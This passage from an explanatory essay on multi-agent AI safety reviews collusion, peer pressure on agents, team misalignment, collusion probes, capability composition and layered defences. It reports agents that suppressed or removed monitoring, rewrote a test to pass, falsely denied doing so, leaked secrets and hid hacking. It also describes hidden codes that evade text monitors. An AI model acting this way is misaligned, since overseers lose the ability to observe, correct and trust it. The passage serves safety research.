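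In these experiments, one model protects another, but the protected model does nothing, so the two are not conspiring. Narrow channels between components would not prevent this. Limiting what the reviewer knows might, because it can't knowingly protect another model if it doesn't know whose work it is marking or what a low mark will lead to. For the office assistant, that would mean sending the reviewer unsigned drafts and keeping decisions about replacing components separate from the review.

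### Conformity to what other agents do

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published a message in which an agent admitted that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, describes how the company tested this peer influence directly.

Check Point placed an agent in a finance team with ten teammates. The agent had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was not allowed to open. The right response was to say that it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board of messages from its teammates. The researchers had written all of these messages in advance, so they could repeat the same situation hundreds of times and change only one thing.

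Teammates' arguments for breaking the rule made the agent less likely to break it. The agent opened the folder in 33% of runs without such arguments, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the costs, and 17% when a teammate asked for the folder in return for an earlier favour.

Examples had the opposite effect. In the main experiment, teammates first agreed to follow the rule, but some then reported that they had changed their minds and opened the file, without asking the agent to do the same.

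| Teammates who changed their minds | Runs in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Four | 74% |
| Eight | 98% |

The first four reversals multiplied the odds of breaking the rule by about 3.6, and the next four by about 17. The second figure is imprecise because 98% is close to 100%, but it suggests that near-unanimity has an additional effect. Laurmaa compares this with Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people often agreed with an obviously wrong majority but did so less often when someone else dissented.

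The agent may have been reasoning from evidence rather than giving in to pressure. It had seen an unverified message claiming that someone had lifted the restriction, and teammates who first obeyed the rule and then opened the file could have seemed to confirm this. Either way, its log would have been of little use to an investigator. In more than 400 violations after at least one teammate had made that switch, the agent never mentioned a teammate. It gave no explanation about 90% of the time and otherwise cited the unverified message.

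The 44% baseline is a poor guide to how often agents break rules, because Check Point adjusted the scenario until the agent was roughly undecided. The experiment also used only one model, which Laurmaa does not name. Check Point sells security products for AI agents. The comparison between conditions is more informative than any of the individual rates. It gives operators a reason to look for several components abandoning the same rule within a short time, even if each case seems minor.

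AE Studio, an AI company, tested what agents would give up in exchange for help. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* reports that nine coding agents had to repair a pricing service and keep a token secret. They could join a forum of 24 other agents that had the solution, but only if they handed over the token and ran an unknown set-up script. In 181 runs with this forum, agents leaked the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On ordinary forums, they leaked the token 2% of the time and never ran the script. Threatening to replace agents that failed raised the share that ran the script from 19% to 34%.

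Of the 43 agents that gave away the token to join, only eight told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Asking each component what it has shared might therefore be an easy and useful check, at least for agents like these.

The results varied a lot by model. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request from the swarm in all 50 of its trials, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leaked material. A model with a true failure rate of up to about 6% could pass 50 trials in a row, so GPT-6.1 Sol might still fail for an operator who runs it thousands of times. But its result suggests that developers can train models to resist this kind of pressure.

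### Teams that lower their standards

A team of agents can also behave worse than its members would individually, without any of them intending it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, compared single models with teams of the same model. They chose 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer was likely to be harmful.

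In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy advised a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies, including a lender that paid $335 million over discriminatory loans. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a joint proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided programming work among several coders, who approved one another's code. One team built a news recommender from articles in which false stories attracted more views, and another decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

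The teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale based on the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and received a perfect ethics score when they did. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. In a task about increasing sales of painkillers, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42.

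Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the division of work. An agent that handles only cost analysis focuses on costs and overlooks the ethical limits on the whole project. Agents that behaved well also failed to correct the others. When some refused to contribute, the rest stopped emailing them and carried on. This meets one of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion, that the plan can succeed without the defectors, although these agents were not conspiring. In the office assistant, a reviewer has more influence than these agents because no draft can go out without its approval.

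Adding simple review steps did not close the gap. This is discouraging for mutual monitoring, but the study has limits. Language models scored the consultancy proposals. Human readers of 74 proposals found the same gap, but their scores agreed only moderately with the models' (a correlation of 0.57). The researchers also chose tasks with a built-in conflict between profit and ethics, and they don't claim that every model shows the effect. They recommend testing a team separately from its individual models.

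### Agents that weakened a monitor during ordinary work

In October 2026, two of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring while doing routine programming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the incidents to 3 and 6 October and OpenAI's disclosure to 20 October. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account.

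On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to create test tasks from staff feedback on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without posting anything there. A system monitoring the work for misbehaviour stalled. The agent first decided that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent it had started to do part of the work agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress them. The subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists and ensured that no results could be saved unless the alerts were suppressed. The monitor continued to record problems, but nobody received alerts about them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

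On 6 October, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from an existing example. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it weakened the instruction, saying to keep the monitor "as appropriate" to the example. Astra and the subagent then took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor, and replaced a test that checked for it with one that required it to be absent. Astra reported the work as finished, and when the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it falsely said no.

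The agents may not have been trying to escape oversight. OpenAI says that both considered whether to keep the safeguards and "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". That is consistent with their weakening the safeguards as a by-product of the task, but it doesn't explain the false denial as easily. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet and is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring in particular. It plans to compare paired tasks, rerun the agents from the same point, and examine their internal activity. In a paired task, an agent might face the same inconvenience from a monitor and from an unrelated piece of software. If it removed the monitor more often, a simple misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation.

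Other agents have hidden their actions more deliberately. The Indian Express mentions research, also from October, on how rogue agents deleted records or made them inaccessible to hide their hacking.

The subagent's objection on 3 October is evidence that one component can recognise another's mistake. It had no effect because the subagent raised it with the agent that was making the mistake and then followed that agent's orders. In the office assistant, a reviewer that reports only to the planner would have the same problem. A reviewer needs a way to alert a person directly, and the planner should not be able to change what the reviewer checks or who receives its alerts.

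OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating, so the security team received no immediate alert, and no system stopped either run. The company has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new work with monitoring turned off. OpenAI has since instructed the model that reviews its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require evidence of adequate monitoring for each type of work and to automatically terminate any work that lacks it. Automatic termination is probably more dependable, because it doesn't require another model to recognise a bad justification for disabling monitoring.

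### Detecting collusion from internal activity

Models can also hide information in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads only their messages may miss it. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) use a two-stage method to try to detect collusion from what happens inside the models.

First, an activation probe reads each agent's internal activity and scores how closely it resembles the activity of agents known to be colluding. The researchers then combine these scores, because the evidence may be weak for each agent and strong for a group. They don't know in advance which agents might be colluding, so they have to consider every group of two or more. One way is to average over all of them:

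Λ = Σ π(G) × p_G(X) / p₀(X)

Here X is the set of scores and G is a possible group of colluders. The ratio p_G(X) / p₀(X) is how many times more likely the scores are if G is colluding than if nobody is, and π(G) is the weight the overseer gives that group. With equal weights, each of the 26 possible groups in a five-part system gets 1/26.

Suppose all five parts of the office assistant run on language models. The reader's score is six times as likely if it is colluding as if it is not, the reviewer's is five times as likely, and each of the other three is half as likely. If the scores are otherwise independent, the likelihood ratio for the reader and the reviewer colluding together is 30. Averaged over all 26 possible groups of two or more parts, the ratio is only about 5. An overseer could use the largest ratio instead of the average, but chance patterns would then cause more false alarms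 unless she also raised the threshold. Rose and colleagues note that nobody knows of a method that is best for every group size and signal strength.

An overseer can also combine evidence while the agents work. If the ratio for each new round is exact, she can multiply the ratios together and raise an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α, however often she checks. For α = 1%, the threshold is 100, so if each round's ratio is 3, she would raise an alarm in the fifth round. She loses this strict guarantee when she has to estimate the ratios over many possible groups.

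Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test the probes. They trained the probes on simulated committees in which some members had secret instructions to push for a particular decision. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on different tasks, including sabotaged code reviews and blackjack. In the blackjack game, one player counted cards and used a private code in ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more.

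The University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that the best probing method for each of four open models scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on blackjack, where 0.5 is chance, so it almost always ranked a colluding game above an honest one. The probes were less reliable on the other tasks. No method was best throughout, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

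Models that read only the table talk were bad at detecting collusion. Claude Sonnet 5, told to look for suspicious behaviour, flagged every game, including the honest ones. In another test, a Claude Sonnet model was given examples of the committee discussions and caught 11 of 20 colluding games. The models could tell colluding games from honest ones only after seeing examples of the kind of code the players used, and an overseer would rarely have such examples.

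Rose and colleagues trained their probes on agents told to collude, but collusion that nobody asks for is more worrying. They cite earlier experiments in which pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to. When they tested the probes on other researchers' examples of uninstructed collusion, the results carried over only partly. In one set of examples, the agents mentioned their coordination in only two of 229 cases, so reading the transcripts would have revealed almost nothing.

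### What the probes respond to

A probe trained this way could be detecting the secret instruction rather than the decision to follow it, because in NARCBench every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the instruction and refused. They simulated 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, and scored the committees before the vote so that its result couldn't reveal the colluders.

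A probe of the type published with NARCBench could not distinguish colluders from refusers, scoring 0.46. A second published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its examples of innocent behaviour. This probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and related private text from the model's input. It had mostly been detecting the text of the prompt, which an operator could read without looking inside the model.

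Some information about the decision remained without the instruction. When the researchers gave agents identical prompts, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on the choices, the probe scored 0.73. They also fine-tuned some agents to have a collusive goal that no prompt mentioned, and the probes scored 0.995. This result is encouraging for detecting goals that come from training, though the probes might have picked up some other trace of the fine-tuning.

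The probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one request in 100,000 involved collusion, staff would have to investigate more than 2,000 alerts for each real case the probe caught. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. Even a text monitor that correctly followed every agent's public position would have caught only 5% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate.

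Colluders may also adapt. Mohsin and Rahman describe a study by Das and colleagues that warned colluding agents about the probe. The probe still ranked colluders above honest agents nearly as well as before, but it caught fewer of them at a fixed threshold, which is what an operator would use.

These probes need access to each model's internal activity, which a company that rents its models usually lacks. This requirement also conflicts with Drexler's advice to use components of different origins. If the office assistant's planner and reviewer came from different developers, they would be less likely to make the same decision, and so less likely to collude. But neither developer could examine both models, so the company couldn't use the probes to detect collusion unless the developers shared their scores.

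## Capabilities that arise only when components are combined

Components can be dangerous together even when none of them colludes or makes a mistake. If the office assistant's reader can open salary records and its mail sender can write to any address, together they can send those records to anyone. The sixth premise, that the whole is safe if every part is safe, assumes that no such combination exists. Whether an operator can rely on the premise depends on how common these combinations are and whether anyone can find them in advance.

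### Calculating what a system can reach

Cosimo Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* represents a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule states which capabilities jointly enable another. One rule for the office assistant would be:

{open records, send mail} → disclose records

The rule applies only if the system has everything on the left. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears:

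C₀ = A
Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus everything that a rule enables from capabilities in Cᵢ

In practice, disclosure would probably take several steps. An engineer might replace the single rule with three:

1. {open records} → quote a salary
2. {quote a salary, write drafts} → write a draft containing a salary
3. {write a draft containing a salary, send mail} → disclose records

An assistant that starts with record access, drafting and mail access gains one capability in each of the first three rounds of the calculation, and the third capability is disclosure. The fourth round adds nothing, so the calculation stops.

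A computer can do this quickly even for large systems. The time it takes grows in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of rules and k is the largest number of requirements in any rule. With 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules of up to five requirements each, the computer needs about 51,000 elementary steps.

### Why safe components can form an unsafe system

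The operator also needs a list of forbidden capabilities, F. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains none of them:

cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

The main theorem is that safe sets of capabilities are not closed under union, meaning that two safe sets can form an unsafe one. The rule about records and mail is enough to prove it. A component that can only open records cannot disclose them, and neither can one that can only send mail, but a system with both capabilities can.

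This result depends on joint requirements. If every rule had just one requirement, an engineer could trace anything the system reached back to a single starting capability. The component with that capability could have reached it alone, so testing that component could in principle have revealed the danger. The sixth premise would hold for such a system, but few useful systems are that simple.

The paper also gives an exact criterion for when a group of individually safe agents is unsafe. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. The group is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include at least one of these sets. Under the three rules above, record access, drafting and mail access form a minimal unsafe set. If the company had a full list of these sets, it could check whether a proposed component would complete any of them.

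Deciding whether a system has any capability it can reach only through joint rules is P-complete, so a computer can answer in a reasonable time. Dividing the work among many processors probably won't speed it up much. The paper also claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would probably make the question infeasible for large sets.

The second claim appears to be a mistake. Checking a set of ten capabilities against the definition takes only 11 closure calculations, one for the whole set and one with each capability removed. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is harder because there can be very many. If a leak takes ten steps and either of two tools can perform each step, the 20 tools form 1,024 minimal unsafe sets.

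A theorem about diminishing returns also seems to be wrong, because it implies that a capability never adds more to a large system than to a small one. Giving mail access to a system that can already open records also gives it the ability to disclose them, while a system with no other capabilities gains only mail access. Neither error affects the main theorem, whose proof is short and easy to check.

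### Old mathematics and unknown rules

The paper acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians call such rules Horn clauses and have known since at least the 1970s that they behave this way, and security researchers have long studied how attackers combine small permissions into larger ones. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, also proves that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, an established language for querying databases. An operator can therefore use existing database methods to update the closure after a small change instead of recalculating it all. The main contribution is to state clearly what the old result means for people who build systems from AI agents.

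In this model, adding capabilities can make a safe system unsafe but never the reverse, so adding a reviewer as another component can't by itself make the office assistant safe. To represent the reviewer's effect, an engineer has to change the rule so that disclosure requires record access, mail access and a way past the reviewer. The model doesn't measure how hard it is to get past the reviewer, which depends on how well the company has isolated the components and how often the reviewer makes mistakes.

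A more serious limitation is that the operator must know every rule in advance. If nobody has noticed that the reader and the coder share a folder, the list contains no rule about it, and the calculation may classify the system as safe. Unknown rules like this are what keep combined capabilities hidden. The closure calculation can reveal unexpected consequences of known rules, which is useful when there are thousands of them, but it can't discover a new way for two components to interact.

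An operator could try to learn the rules from logs of earlier work. *Safety is Non-Compositional* lists this as an open problem, and logs contain only combinations that have already occurred.

### How often capabilities depend on one another

The paper examined 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public collections to find out whether joint dependencies are common in practice. In its example of booking a trip, comparing prices requires the traveller's profile, a list of flights and a list of hotels. Overall, 42.6% of the records contained at least one joint dependency (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other).

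This result suggests that a model in which each capability depends on only one other would misrepresent a lot of real work. It doesn't mean that 42.6% of systems have a dangerous combined capability, because the dependencies were ordinary parts of useful tasks.

The exact figure is less certain. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in one collection. Two people who checked a sample mostly agreed with each other, but the rule may still count too many or too few. The paper describes tests on two more collections but lists their results as "pending". In the follow-up, Spera gives the same 42.6% as the share of sessions in a telecommunications company's system, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier description.

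Spera also has a commercial interest in the method. He works for Minerva CQ, and the first paper mentions a provisional patent. His companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), applies the same calculation to customer-service agents to find "emergent commercial goals", which are profitable goals that two agents can reach together but neither can reach alone. Independent confirmation of the measurements would be good, but his commercial interest is no reason to doubt the proof, which readers can check themselves.

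Operators can't simply prevent components from gaining new capabilities together, because companies build modular systems largely so that the parts can do more in combination. The office assistant, for example, would be useless if what its reading component found could never affect its letters.

### Dangerous pairs in a public registry

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous combinations among agent "skills", which are packages of instructions and programs that people install to give an agent new abilities. They collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and used a program to search each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network or using passwords. They then defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. For example, a skill that could both read files and send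 data might be able to leak those files.

The program cleared 651 skills when it checked them one at a time. These form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of them had a forbidden combination that neither skill had by itself. In most of the flagged pairs, one skill could read files and the other could send data.

Most of these warnings were false alarms, partly because the program often misidentified what a skill could do. The researchers checked whether the risk was real in 200 examples, each a flagged pair and one forbidden combination. After weighting the results by how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of the warnings were valid. That would mean roughly 4% of all pairs were risky, assuming that each pair's warnings were either all valid or all false.

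Two language models assessed each example before a person made the final decision. The person could see the models' assessments and never overruled them in the 159 of 200 cases where they agreed. The models may have been right every time, or their answers may have influenced the person. Even so, if the true figure is near 4%, checking skills separately would miss thousands of risky pairs in this one registry.

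An agent won't necessarily use a capability it has. The researchers gave Claude models some of the risky pairs and asked them directly to download and run an unknown program. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands to do both in 36 of 39 trials and only the download command in the other three. In a smaller, more tightly controlled test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused, while Claude Opus 4.7 usually issued the download command but never tried to run the program.

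Six models from other developers then received the same request with different skills installed. They agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair, so the pair did not make them more willing to comply. Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination of skills determines what an agent can reach, but whether it tries depends on the model.

The Claude agents could also run commands on their computer without using any of these skills. If an agent already has such broad access, keeping two skills apart gives little protection. The sixth premise therefore depends on the first, because controlling how components combine is only worthwhile if each lacks something that another has.

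People can also create harmful combinations on purpose. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that skills that appear safe separately can cause harm when an agent uses them together.

### The cost of testing combinations

Without a complete list of rules, an operator has to run the components together and see what happens. Twenty components can form about a million groups, including 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. If each test took an hour, testing the pairs would take about eight days, the groups of three another 48 days, and all the groups about 120 years.

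The closure model seems to offer a shortcut. Every subset of a safe set is also safe, so if one calculation shows that all 20 components are safe together, no smaller group needs checking. If the whole system is unsafe, the operator can find a minimal unsafe group with 20 more calculations, by removing each component in turn and putting it back only if the remaining system is safe without it.

This shortcut doesn't work for tests of real components. A closure calculation finds everything the system can reach under the known rules, but a test shows only what the components did with the tasks they received. All 20 components might work together for a month without any employee making the unusual request that combines two of them dangerously. Testers are more likely to find the danger if they choose a small group of components and deliberately look for harm it could cause.

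Testing only pairs would take much less work, and it would be enough if every dangerous group contained a dangerous pair. That condition holds for the ten combinations in Wang and colleagues' study, since each one that involves three capabilities also includes a forbidden pair, but it may not hold for dangerous capabilities in general. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents learned about their scorer by pooling experiments from separate runs, and tests of two agents at a time might well have missed this.

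A public registry makes exhaustive testing even less practical. Wang and colleagues found 5,128 skills listed on ClawHub, which could form about 13 million pairs and 22 billion groups of three. They suggest checking only the skills a user has installed. Whenever the user adds another, a program combines the capabilities of all the installed skills and looks for ten forbidden patterns. The check takes less than a millisecond, so it can run routinely, but it finds only those ten patterns.

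### When safety does carry over

If an operator can state precisely what must never happen, she may be able to give each component a rule that prevents it however the components are combined, without having to list the dangerous combinations. Rules about information flow are an example.

CaMeL uses rules of this kind. It labels each value with who may read it, and the label carries over to anything computed from that value. If every path in the office assistant preserved such labels and the mail sender enforced them, a salary marked as confidential couldn't reach a client through any series of components, including one the operator hadn't foreseen.

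Some security properties can hold for each component but fail when engineers connect the components. Wang and colleagues cite McCullough's result that this can happen to noninterference, the condition that one component's inputs don't affect what another can observe. Components that behave randomly, as language models often do, provide a simple example.

Suppose the reader and the planner send each other a random number of private messages. At the end of the day, each posts publicly whether it handled an odd or an even number. The reader also counts the confidential payroll requests it handles. Either post alone looks random. But each message between the two adds one to both counts, so the posts differ exactly when the number of payroll requests is odd. Anyone who sees both posts can therefore tell whether that number is odd or even, which they couldn't tell from either post alone.

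Labels would prevent this leak, because the reader's count depends on confidential requests and would inherit their restrictions. But inherited restrictions can be too strict for ordinary work. The assistant has to send some figures to clients, so somebody must decide when to relax a label, and each exception could allow a leak. Labels also don't prevent harms that involve no restricted information, such as a misleading letter based on public facts.

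Assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists have used since at least the early 1980s, can cover other kinds of harm. Each component has a contract that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the rest of the system. Let ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ mean that component M guarantees G whenever the components around it satisfy A. The simplest rule for combining two components is:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩

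"True" means that a component assumes nothing, and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two components running together. In the office assistant, the mail sender could guarantee that no salary leaves the company, assuming it receives only drafts without salaries. If the reviewer guarantees never to pass on a draft with a salary, and the mail sender receives drafts only from the reviewer, then the combined system never sends a salary outside the company.

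The contracts have to support one another without being circular. Suppose the reviewer guarantees clean drafts only if the planner has removed any salaries, while the planner guarantees clean drafts only if the reviewer removes them. Both components could fulfil their contracts while drafts containing salaries went out every day. Engineers can sometimes use circular contracts safely if each component's next step relies only on what the others have already done, because then no component can be the first to break its contract. But they have to prove this for the particular system.

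This doesn't contradict the theorem about unsafe combinations. A component that reads records but never sends mail and one that sends mail but never opens records both work as designed, but neither has a guarantee covering salaries that arrive from another component. As *Safety is Non-Compositional* notes, assume-guarantee methods verify a fixed system against a property stated in advance. They don't list everything a growing system might be able to do. A contract can therefore prevent a known kind of harm even when it arises by an unknown route, but it can't protect against a kind of harm that nobody thought of.

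It's also hard to prove that a language model will fulfil a contract. An operator can have simple programs enforce the most important guarantees, such as one that blocks any message containing a number from the salary file. Even this program would miss a salary that was rounded or written out in words.

Where proof is impossible, the operator can estimate how often each contract fails. If n contracts are enough to prevent the harm, and contract i fails with probability pᵢ, then

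P(harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If three contracts each fail once in 1,000 cases, at least one of them will fail in no more than three in 1,000. Unlike the calculation for two reviewers who check the same draft, this limit doesn't require the failures to be independent. But the contracts depend on one another, so one failure may be enough to cause harm, and adding components to the chain raises the limit.

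### General intelligence spread over many agents

The operator of an office assistant knows which components it has, but when agents with different owners find and hire one another, there may be no complete list of the agents involved. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first appear in such a network. The paper defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Under its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, a group of agents with complementary skills would have this ability even though no single agent did.

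The Google DeepMind researchers illustrate the idea with a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts figures from the documents, and a fourth writes code to analyse those figures. The coordinator combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone. AGI would require similar cooperation across a far wider range of tasks.

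They expect this mainly for economic reasons. A leading general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often choose cheaper models or specialised agents and will need ways to send each task to the right one. Standard communication protocols make it easier to connect agents. If connecting them remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general capabilities will take longer to emerge, but if it becomes very cheap, the network could grow faster than its safety measures.

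The change could be gradual, as agents acquire more skills, or sudden, if somebody introduces a much better orchestrator. It might not require an orchestrator, since agents could discover and buy one another's services. People could also be part of the network. If agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow expert or physical tasks, the researchers would still count the result as a weaker form of patchwork AGI.

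Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, which their hypothesis resembles. Drexler hoped that people would design the collection of services to be safe, but Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a collection that nobody designed. A single developer who deliberately built AGI from modules would at least have an opportunity to add safeguards.

Progress in individual models has weakened part of the argument. According to the paper, most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, meaning it could complete tasks of that length about half the time. As single models become more capable, they have less need for other agents, so AGI may be more likely to appear in one model first. The safety problem would remain, because capable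 agents can also combine into something more dangerous than any of them alone.

### Recognising a patchwork AGI

A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork AGI might have no release date. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, over a broad enough range to count as general intelligence. They propose tracking three things:

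- the difficulty of the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete
- how often new collaborations produce new kinds of capability
- whether some agents form stable, closely connected groups, which the researchers call "intelligence cores"

The first part of this test doesn't distinguish AGI from ordinary modular products, since even the four agents that wrote the financial report would pass it. The test therefore depends almost entirely on the range of tasks, and the researchers don't specify how broad that range has to be. They accept that there may be no clear threshold and also recommend watching how quickly collective capabilities grow.

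Observers would also need to see which agents are working together. This is difficult when each company keeps its own logs, and because agents may stop, copy themselves or start new agents. A search for stable groups could miss one that kept working towards the same goal while its members constantly changed.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose putting agents in controlled markets, where rules govern their dealings with one another and with the outside world. The design has four layers of defence.

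| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Control how agents interact | Monitored connections to the outside world, limits on each agent's access, and automatic halts when activity surges |
| Baseline agent safety | Set minimum standards for each agent | Resistance to malicious prompts, and a reliable way to stop an agent and any work it has delegated |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find problems that nobody anticipated | Searches for intelligence cores, human overseers, and simulated attacks on groups of agents |
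| Regulation | Give outside authorities some control | Safety standards, insurance priced by risk, and measures against groups that accumulate too much computing power |

The first layer addresses dangerous combinations most directly. For example, the market could separate agents that run code from agents that access data and route every request between them through a monitored gateway. This would interrupt a joint rule before it could take effect. If a group's success rate on test tasks suddenly jumped, the market could quarantine the group or limit its resources. The researchers would also hide some of the conditions that trigger these measures, so that agents couldn't keep their activity just below a known limit.

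Baseline safety isn't enough on its own, because agents that each meet the standard may still form an unsafe group. But it would make the other layers of protection more effective. For instance, an overseer can halt a group only if every agent in it can be stopped, including any that the original agents delegated work to.

The researchers think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could control the agents' visible interactions instead of trying to align an opaque mind. This argument is close to the original case for modular AI, and it also depends on readable messages and isolation.

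Isolating the market would make it safer but less useful, because agents are valuable for what they can do in the outside world, and every connection that lets them act there could also let something dangerous out. Requiring human approval for important actions would help, although the researchers warn that capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people giving it. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers were willing to pay more for certified safety. Many of the proposed measures are not yet fully developed.

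Tomašev and colleagues say the four layers would together be robust enough if their failures were "largely uncorrelated". If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten, and the misses were independent, only one event in 10,000 would get past all four. But even separately written programs don't usually fail independently, and these layers share weaknesses. Automatic halts, monitoring and legal accountability all rely on records of what agents do in the market. If agents communicated outside it, all three could fail at once, and checks on individual agents might not reveal what the group was doing. If that happened in 1% of dangerous events, at least one event in 100 could get through.

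## Errors and gaps in responsibility that division introduces

Dividing a system can also cause ordinary accidents, in which no component has a dangerous capability or hides anything. Suppose that in November a client asks the office assistant for a quote. The reader finds the price in a file headed "Prices from 1 January" and returns the figure without the heading. The coder multiplies it by the quantity, the reviewer confirms that the price matches the file, and the mail sender sends the quote. The client now has a written offer at a price that doesn't apply yet, although every component followed its instructions. A single model that read the file and wrote the quote would have had the heading in its context, and might have caught the mistake.

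### Accidents in which every part works

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, many parts affect one another, often in ways that operators can't foresee or observe directly. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the others, leaving little time to intervene. The flow of oil through a pipeline is easy to follow, but in a nuclear plant, several minor faults can combine unexpectedly and spread before the staff understand what is happening.

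Nancy Leveson, who tested N-version programming with John Knight, has emphasised that harm can also arise without any faulty part. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. As the craft's legs unfolded, their sensors produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew could happen. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The software met its written requirements, which didn't mention the false signal.

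*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) applies this reasoning to teams of AI agents and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system. In the office assistant, no single component is responsible for the rule that a price must be valid on the day of the quote, so the company could test all five without finding the problem.

### Looser connections and just-in-time assembly

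Perrow's analysis gives a reason to favour modular systems, provided their parts are loosely coupled. If the mail sender holds each quote for ten minutes before sending it, somebody has time to stop it. If the company can replace a faulty coder without stopping the other components, a fault is less likely to spread.

An operator can also assemble capabilities only when a task needs them and remove them afterwards. Manufacturers call this just-in-time assembly. Plants that make nuclear fuel similarly keep little enriched uranium in one place so that it can't accidentally reach a critical mass. The office assistant could receive mail access only after the reviewer approves a draft. If it had access for six minutes of an eight-hour day, it could send an unexpected message during only about 1% of that day.

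The same idea applies to a model's memory. In 2023, Microsoft limited Bing chatbot sessions to five turns after long conversations seemed to make the chatbot behave erratically. Resetting a component between tasks also limits how far a misunderstanding can carry over. But just-in-time assembly offers no protection while the capabilities are combined. Sending a quote requires both the price file and mail access, so the wrong price would still have gone out.

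A more general objection is that division creates connections. Doubling the office assistant's five components would raise the number of possible one-way connections from 20 to 90. Whatever assembles the capabilities is another component, and it can connect any of the others. Perrow noted that safety devices sometimes contribute to accidents because they make a system more complex. But ten components in a line need only nine connections, so a modular system can stay fairly simple if its designers forbid most of the possible connections.

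### How teams of agents fail

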